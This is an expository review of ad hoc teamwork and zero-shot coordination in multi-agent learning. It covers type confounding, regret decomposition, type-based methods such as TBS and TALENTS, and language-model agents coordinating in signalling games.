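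Type confounding occurs only when the response being tried is linked to the partner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if every response meets the same mix of partners, the totals cannot reverse a ranking that holds within every type. The designer of a simulator can easily arrange this by drawing the partner and the response separately at random, or by playing every response equally often with every partner. Random draws may still produce an uneven mix in a small sample, but the imbalance shrinks as the data grow.

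Much current training already draws partners independently. In the standard procedure that *JaxAHT* follows, for example, the ego agent trains with teammates sampled from a prepared set. However, random partners are not enough if the agent looks at its partner before choosing a response. Among the kidney patients, treatment became linked to the stones because doctors examined the stones before choosing a treatment, even though patients did not arrive according to the treatment they would receive.

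An agent that adapts to its partner does something similar. This is harmless if the agent compares responses only across situations that looked the same to it when it chose, like a doctor comparing treatments for stones of the same size. It causes problems if the agent chooses using detailed observations but records the result under a broad type.

The risk is greatest with stored data, because whoever collected it may have known something the records leave out. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes this case. If a hidden factor influenced both the past choices and their results, a learner generally cannot work out the effect of a choice without further assumptions or information.

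CTCAT has the same limit. Xing and colleagues assume that the partner's identity is the only confounder and that the training data always record it, which is reasonable for programs in a simulator but less so for anonymous records of human play. Even dividing patients by stone size might not be enough. Bottou points out that an experienced surgeon's availability could have affected both the choice of operation and its success, and that nobody can tell from the table whether accounting for this would reverse the conclusion again. Choosing treatments at random would remove the doubt, because the surgeon's availability could not then influence the choice.

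Full reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which such reversals occurred in at most about 3 per cent of randomly generated tables. But real training data are not random tables, so the figure is only a rough guide.

No one seems to have published a rebuttal or independent replication of Xing and colleagues' result since 2023. The JaxAHT benchmark includes the algorithms LIAM and MeLIBA but not CTCAT, so it does not show whether the correction helps in standard tasks.

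### When the response changes who the partners are

Sometimes the uncorrected totals are the right ones. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, states that an action that makes success more likely in every subgroup must also make it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups.

When partners can choose whom to work with, a response might well change the mix of partners it gets. Suppose a warehouse robot works in a way that attracts the most skilled staff. Giving every response the same mix of partners would hide the benefit of attracting better ones. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses games with rules for partner selection and finds that the resulting mix of opponents changes what the agents can earn, and that two of the rules promote cooperation.

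The designer cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a response attracted its partners or merely happened to be used with them. The designer also has to know how the agents came to be paired.

This also matters for the kidney-stone simulation. If patients had arrived independently of the treatment chosen, keyhole surgery would have succeeded about 78 per cent of the time. All five rival algorithms estimated 83 or 84 per cent, so the simulation evidently supplied easier patients whenever a learner chose keyhole surgery. If choosing keyhole surgery really did bring easier patients, it would be the better choice for a learner maximising its success rate. In a hospital, choosing an operation does not change the size of the patient's stone, so the corrected figures are the relevant ones.

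### Partners who want something else

Better grouping and reweighting don't help with a partner who fits no type. This can happen when the designer prepared only for partners who share the ego agent's goal, and the partner has a different one. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* examines what an agent should do when its partner may share all, some or none of its goals.

The researchers adapted the corner-reaching game so that each corner is worth 1 to some agents and 0 to others. Both agents must still go to the same corner to score there. They also added a centre tile worth 0.2, which an agent can reach alone. An agent that steps on any of the five tiles must stay there. The ego agent sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals.

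A goal is worth pursuing if the ego agent wants it and can either achieve it alone or find a partner who wants it too. The centre tile gives a reward of 0.2 whatever the partner does, so 0.2 is the game's security value. Going to a valuable corner has a higher expected reward if the chance of meeting the partner there is above one in five.

When the agents shared at least one goal, every method tested came close to a hand-written policy that was given everyone's goals. When they shared none, every method did considerably worse, because the agents often went to a corner where nobody would join them. An agent trained with PPO, a general-purpose learning algorithm, chose the correct tile less than 30 per cent of the time. The payoffs may explain part of this, since an agent loses only 0.2 by going to a corner alone but 0.8 by missing a willing partner.

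The researchers' own method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from pursuing it. It first learns how to pursue each goal by imitating recorded play, since the best way to reach a corner or collect a fruit is the same for every agent. It then uses reinforcement learning to learn which goal to choose, a choice that depends on both agents' preferences.

In a harder game, agents collected apples, oranges and plums, and some of the fruit needed two agents to pick. GRILL went for worthwhile goals more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not its partner shared them. PPO, LIAM and OMG (which predicts a partner's next subgoal) all tried to collect fruit that would earn them nothing. But when the partner shared its goals, GRILL cooperated too little, and slightly less than the other three methods.

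The researchers also tested a version of GRILL that learned to predict its partner's actions, as LIAM does. In the fruit game, prediction raised the average return by only 5.5 per cent when the agent had a fairly clear signal of its partner's goals, but by 95.2 per cent when the signal was much noisier and by 142.6 per cent when there was no signal. An agent can therefore learn a good deal about its partner's goals from the partner's actions, but this helps little if the goals are already clear.

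Both games had two agents, a fixed list of possible goals and a grid that the ego agent could see in full. GRILL can handle a partner who wants a different goal on the list, but the experiments don't test a partner whose goal isn't on it. Albrecht and colleagues' test might reveal such a partner by rejecting every hypothesised type, but the agent would still need something useful to do. In the corner game it can go to the centre tile, but it has no such fallback in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone.

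## What specialists gain and generalists lose

A perfect specialist, used with its own partner from the first move, has a cooperative regret of zero. An agent that shares responses among partners usually earns less, and its shortfall has three possible parts:

- *Grouping loss*: the response that is best for the type is not best for this partner.
- *Training loss*: the agent never learned the best response for the type, or one network failed to learn all the responses it needed.
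- *Identification loss*: the agent spent time finding the type, or picked the wrong one.

Let b be a best response to partner p, u the best single response to p's type, and v the response that training actually produced for that type. Then

regret = [R(b, p) − R(u, p)] + [R(u, p) − R(v, p)] + [R(v, p) − R(agent, p)]

The bracketed terms are the grouping, training and identification losses. R(agent, p) is what the agent earns when it must identify the type itself. Type confounding adds to the training loss because the agent learns a different response even though a suitable one exists.

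Suppose an agent in the four-corner game has only the responses "go to A" and "go to B". With the partner who goes to C, it scores 6 instead of 8, a grouping loss of 2. It has no identification loss with that partner, because A and B score the same. With the partner who goes to B, it has no grouping loss, but it has an identification loss of 10 points in every round it chooses A. Any points it loses by failing to reach the corner it is heading for are training loss.

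An experimenter can measure identification loss by telling the agent its teammate's type, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their informed agent. This is harder with a single network that has no separate responses, because a low score may mean either that the network cannot recognise the teammate or that it never learned what to do with that teammate.

### Short and long encounters

Suppose an agent has all four corner responses and sees where its partner went after each round. In the first round it knows nothing and averages 5.5. In every later round it averages 9. Over T rounds, its average is

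[5.5 + 9(T − 1)] / T = 9 − 3.5/T

An agent with only responses A and B also averages 5.5 in the first round and 8 in each later round, so its average over T rounds is 8 − 2.5/T.

| Rounds with the same partner | Four responses | Two responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 6.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8.65 | 7.75 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 8.97 | 7.98 | 0.99 |

Recognising the partner adds nothing in a single round, because the information comes too late to use. In a long series it adds nearly the full 3.5 points per round. The two extra responses also add nothing in one round, but they add 9 points in total over ten rounds.

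Trained agents can come close to this kind of limit. *ConventionPlay* includes a 20-round game in which two players try to choose the same one of eight actions. If the partner always repeats one action, an agent that guesses once and then copies should match in (1/8 + 19)/20, or 95.6 per cent, of the rounds. When every action gave the same reward, a generalist trained with Fictitious Co-Play partners achieved 95.2 per cent of the maximum return, and one trained with LIPO's partners achieved 95.6. Nearly all of their shortfall was therefore identification loss, and a library of eight specialists would have had to make the same first guess. Generalists trained with CoMeDi's partners got only 68 to 69 per cent, a shortfall too large for one wrong guess to explain. CoMeDi's 20 training partners may not have covered all eight actions.

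Copying the partner is no longer the best response when some actions earn a higher reward and the partner is willing to change. An agent that has trained only with stubborn partners never learns to suggest a better action. ConventionPlay therefore adds partners that can follow some conventions but not others. It uses cross-play scores to group self-play agents by convention, then trains each new partner with agents from a few of those groups. The ego agent trains with both stubborn and adaptable partners.

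The resulting agent tries out better conventions before settling on one. With a partner that always chose the lowest-reward action, it took three to six rounds to accept that action, while most other agents accepted it within one to three. The table shows the percentage of each partner's achievable return that the agent earned when every convention had a different reward. In the rendezvous task, two agents have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object together by one of five methods.

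| Task | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 95.3 | 86.0 | 39.3 | 81.1 |
| Rendezvous | 87.4 | 96.7 | 74.8 | 91.3 |
| Task-Relay | 53.4 | 62.9 | 18.2 | 67.4 |

The Task-Relay scores for Fictitious Co-Play varied widely between training runs. Agents in Task-Relay can get stuck waiting for each other to commit to a method, which probably explains some of the very low scores.

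According to the paper, probing lowers the average score with fixed partners by no more than about 5 per cent. But the loss occurs mainly with partners whose convention earns few points, and they hardly affect an average measured in points. When every partner counts equally, as in the table, the loss in the matching game is about nine percentage points. It would shrink in a longer game, because the agent probes only at the start. Three wasted rounds are 15 per cent of a 20-round game but 1.5 per cent of a 200-round game.

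### Few partners and many

Dividing partners into types should help most when there are too many different responses for one network to learn. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) first tests this in a small signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, using a code that differs from one Alice to another. Bob scores 1 for guessing the number correctly, −1 for a wrong guess and 0 for passing. He then learns the true number, and the game continues for 16 rounds.

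Bob can use one response for all 24 codes that give each number its own letter. He passes on a letter until he has seen what it means or can work it out by elimination, and then answers whenever it appears. If all 24 codes are equally likely, this averages about 13 points out of 16. The roughly three points he loses while learning the code are identification loss. A Bob with a separate specialist for each code would also need several rounds to find the right one.

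A single network trained with a small pool of Alices did about as well as Ni and colleagues' type-based agent, but it fell behind as the pool grew. One policy can handle every code, so the gap came from training rather than from a limit on what a generalist could do. The researchers think the network settled on fixed behaviour that was acceptable with most partners because that was easier to learn than adapting.

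Their own method, TBS, works as follows:

1. Train a pool of agent pairs by self-play and test them in cross-play.
2. Group pairs that play well together, using a clustering algorithm that also chooses the number of groups.
3. Train one response for each group.
4. Train a network for each group to predict what a partner will do next, such as put an onion in a pot, and one more network on all the groups together.
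5. During play, use the response for the group whose predictions have been closest to those of the general network.

For two pairs A and B, the similarity used in step 2 is

s(A, B) = [ R(A₁, B₂) + R(B₁, A₂) ] / [ R(A₁, A₂) + R(B₁, B₂) ]

In the four-corner game, a pair that meets at A and a pair that meets at C have a similarity of (6 + 6)/(10 + 8), or 0.67. The similarity is 0 for A and B, and for C and D. The score therefore discourages the harmful grouping {A, B} and {C, D}, which sorting by position would allow. It can also split partners unnecessarily. Two stubborn drivers who keep to opposite sides have a similarity of 0, although "take the same side" suits both if the ego agent can see them in time. Splitting them requires extra training but doesn't reduce the return, as long as the agent can tell the groups apart.

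Ni and colleagues then used ten training partners and ten unseen test partners in each of seven Overcooked kitchens. TBS matched or beat a single response to the whole pool in six of the seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. On average, it also outperformed CBPR, another type-based method, which chooses among specialists by updating a belief. Yet CBPR more often chose the action that the test partner's original teammate would have chosen. Agreeing with a specialist more often evidently doesn't guarantee a higher return, perhaps because a few moves matter much more than the rest.

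The researchers varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit, the kitchen they considered hardest. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but TBS improved more. The number of groups mattered less, and the average score stayed between about 0.7 and 0.8 on the paper's scale with two to five groups. The algorithm chose three groups in the paper's example kitchen.

Dividing the pool takes far less training time than preparing a separate response for each partner. Each response took one to two hours on a graphics processor, so three responses took three to six hours, plus one to three for the prediction networks. Separate responses to 75 partners would take 75 to 150 hours. But three responses also take three times as much training as one. If the single response received the same 40 million steps as each specialist, as the published settings suggest, some of TBS's advantage may come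 from the extra training.

TBS picks its first response at random because it has not yet seen its partner act. A 400-step game leaves it time to correct a bad choice. The agent did worse when it reconsidered less often, and generally worse when it looked only at recent moves. In a game of a few steps, a single cautious response could easily be better than a specialist chosen at random.

A designer can also use types to choose training partners for a single network. ConventionPlay tests this in a version of the matching game where some conventions are much easier to find than others, so most self-play partners follow the easiest one. Sampling a convention first and then a partner who follows it gave the network as much practice with rare conventions as with common ones. This raised the return by up to 40 per cent when test partners were spread evenly over the conventions. The gain was largest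 when the method was given the correct number of conventions, but every number tested was better than no rebalancing.

### Familiar partners and strangers

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains one network to play with different types of partner. Its method, TALENTS, compresses recorded play into vectors, groups the vectors into types, and generates new training partners of each type. Each type adds its own adjustments to the network's scores for the possible actions, so the agent can learn cooking once and still favour different actions with different types.

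The researchers tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits. The 12 unseen test partners had each trained with extra rewards for particular habits. The table compares TALENTS with a single response to each of two training populations, one from Fictitious Co-Play and one made up of partners with trained habits, like the test partners.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play population: single response | Fictitious Co-Play population: TALENTS | Habit-based population: single response | Habit-based population: TALENTS |
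|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 427 | 710 | 470 | 842 |
| Hallway | 366 | 636 | 454 | 643 |
| Ring | 289 | 596 | 640 | 648 |
| Forced Coordination | 56 | 34 | 79 | 57 |

In Ring, using types more than doubled the score when the test partners differed from the training population, but made almost no difference when they were similar. We would expect this if a single network plays well with familiar partners and poorly with unfamiliar ones. The results from the other kitchens fit this explanation less well, since TALENTS scored far higher in Open with either kind of partner.

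Some of TALENTS' advantage over the single response could come from training with generated partners. But GAMMA also generates partners, without using types, and TALENTS beat it by about 90 to 270 points in the first three kitchens of the table, so the types or the way the agent used them probably helped too.

In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, the single response scored higher. It also scored higher with a third training population, though none of the three differences was much larger than its margin of error. The researchers suggest that many generated partners were incompetent, so the ego agent rarely earned a reward to learn from. If so, the lower scores come from a problem in training that better identification could not fix.

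TALENTS chooses the type whose predictions have best fitted the partner's recent actions. It also mixes a little of every type back into its belief in case the partner changes. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers did this after every game, but TALENTS does it after every step. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this mixing failed to update its belief to the new partner and earned less for the rest of the game.

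The paper states that an agent paired with a truly new partner will do no worse than the best response to the closest known type. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, limiting only how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of the best sequence of types, given enough time. It does not limit lost return, because the best response to the type that best predicts a partner may still be the wrong response to that partner. The researchers acknowledge that the agent generalises only to partners who behave similarly to those in its training data.

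TALENTS worked with people despite training without human data. In one study, 119 participants each played a four-minute game with each of TALENTS, GAMMA and the single response. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others. Like Fictitious Co-Play's human trials, the study had no specialists for comparison.

### What happens with equal training budgets

Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret if some methods receive more training or more careful tuning. *JaxAHT* controlled for both in two foraging tasks, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. For each method on each task, it tried up to 140 settings and chose the best using partners that appeared in neither training nor the final test.

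No method of producing partners was best on every task. ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were strongest overall, each coming first on at least one task, while COLE, which gives more weight to partners that are hard to work with, was often the weakest. Fictitious Co-Play did surprisingly well, given that its weaknesses had motivated several of the rival methods. The benchmark's developers suspect that earlier comparisons controlled training less carefully. This is also a reason to be cautious about the gains of TBS and TALENTS, which the benchmark did not include.

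The final training runs took 195 million steps per method on four of the tasks and 390 million in Coordination Ring. If each single-partner response takes 10 million steps, 195 million steps are enough to train 19 specialists. A designer with a few known partners might well prefer the specialists. With hundreds of partners, the generalist takes fewer steps to train, and when partners are unavailable for practice, it is the only option. The search for good settings took far more steps than the final run, since trying 140 settings for 130 million steps each takes 18.2 billion steps for one method on one task.

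The benchmark also tested whether it helps to make a network describe its partner explicitly, as MeLIBA and LIAM do. All the agents had memory. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than an agent trained only to maximise its return, and LIAM did better in one of the two kitchens. In foraging, neither helped, and in small Hanabi both did markedly worse. The developers explain that Overcooked partners take different roles, such as carrying onions or delivering dishes, so the best response varies sharply between partners. Elsewhere, memory may be enough, and the extra task of describing the partner may compete with learning to play well.

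The developers scored each agent by dividing its return with a partner by the estimated best-response return. Where a generalist beat the original estimate, they raised the estimate to the highest return any agent achieved. Even a raised estimate may be too low, which would make the generalists look closer to a perfect specialist than they are.

### Language models that have not trained together

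Language models already have general skills and can often communicate with each other, so a new partner doesn't necessarily require a new training run. But misunderstandings can still greatly reduce their performance. To separate this loss from the difficulty of the maze, Davidson and colleagues also gave both half-maps to a single agent. Having to combine the half-maps lowered the scores of only about a third of the models, while nearly all did worse in pairs.

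A clear opening message prevented much of the loss. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second, where 1 means reaching the goal. In the published example of an opening, o3 defined a coordinate system, gave the starting position and asked for the missing information. When it spoke second, it tended to imitate its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the result even when a weaker model then took over. Bringing o3 in later helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking. Agents that can talk may therefore avoid most of the identification loss by stating a convention at the start instead of inferring it.

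Copies of the same model also tend to understand each other better than different models do. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether separate instances could coordinate in a natural-language signalling game. On 30 word pairs that the models could solve with copies of themselves, pairs of different models succeeded between 53 and 83 per cent of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers selected word pairs that the copies had already solved, and the copies might not have solved all of them on a second attempt.

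When agents cannot talk freely, a language model may follow a convention that its partner does not share. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses 5. Removing the wall therefore guarantees a score of 5. If Bob instead guesses from the light and reads it correctly with probability x, the expected score is 20x − 10, which exceeds 5 only when x is above 0.75.

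Without an agreed code, x should be about 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall. Most models often failed to remove it, and mixed pairs scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", each treating its own reading as the natural one. Gemini did coordinate with copies of itself. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent when told its partner was an identical copy. It apparently assumed two copies would agree on a code, although its own answers were inconsistent.

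Stronger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B made the safe choice more often than a much larger model from the same family. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Models did better, matching human players, in a different game where the meaning of the words pointed to an answer.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short instructions to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. In the cat-and-dog game, the agents now consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the instructions lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six and GPT-5.2's in five. The instructions are an easy substitute for training with every possible partner, provided that independent developers agree to use them.

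The instructions also made agents too cautious in games where they had time to establish a convention. Suppose Alice and Bob play the cat-and-dog game T times. If she uses the light and he guesses its meaning, they average 0 in the first round, but he learns from the score which meaning was right. If she keeps to the same code, they earn 10 in every later round, an average of 10 − 10/T per round. A pair that always avoids arbitrary conventions earns the safe 5 each round, so using the light gives a higher average if the game lasts at least three rounds, and that average reaches 9 over ten rounds.
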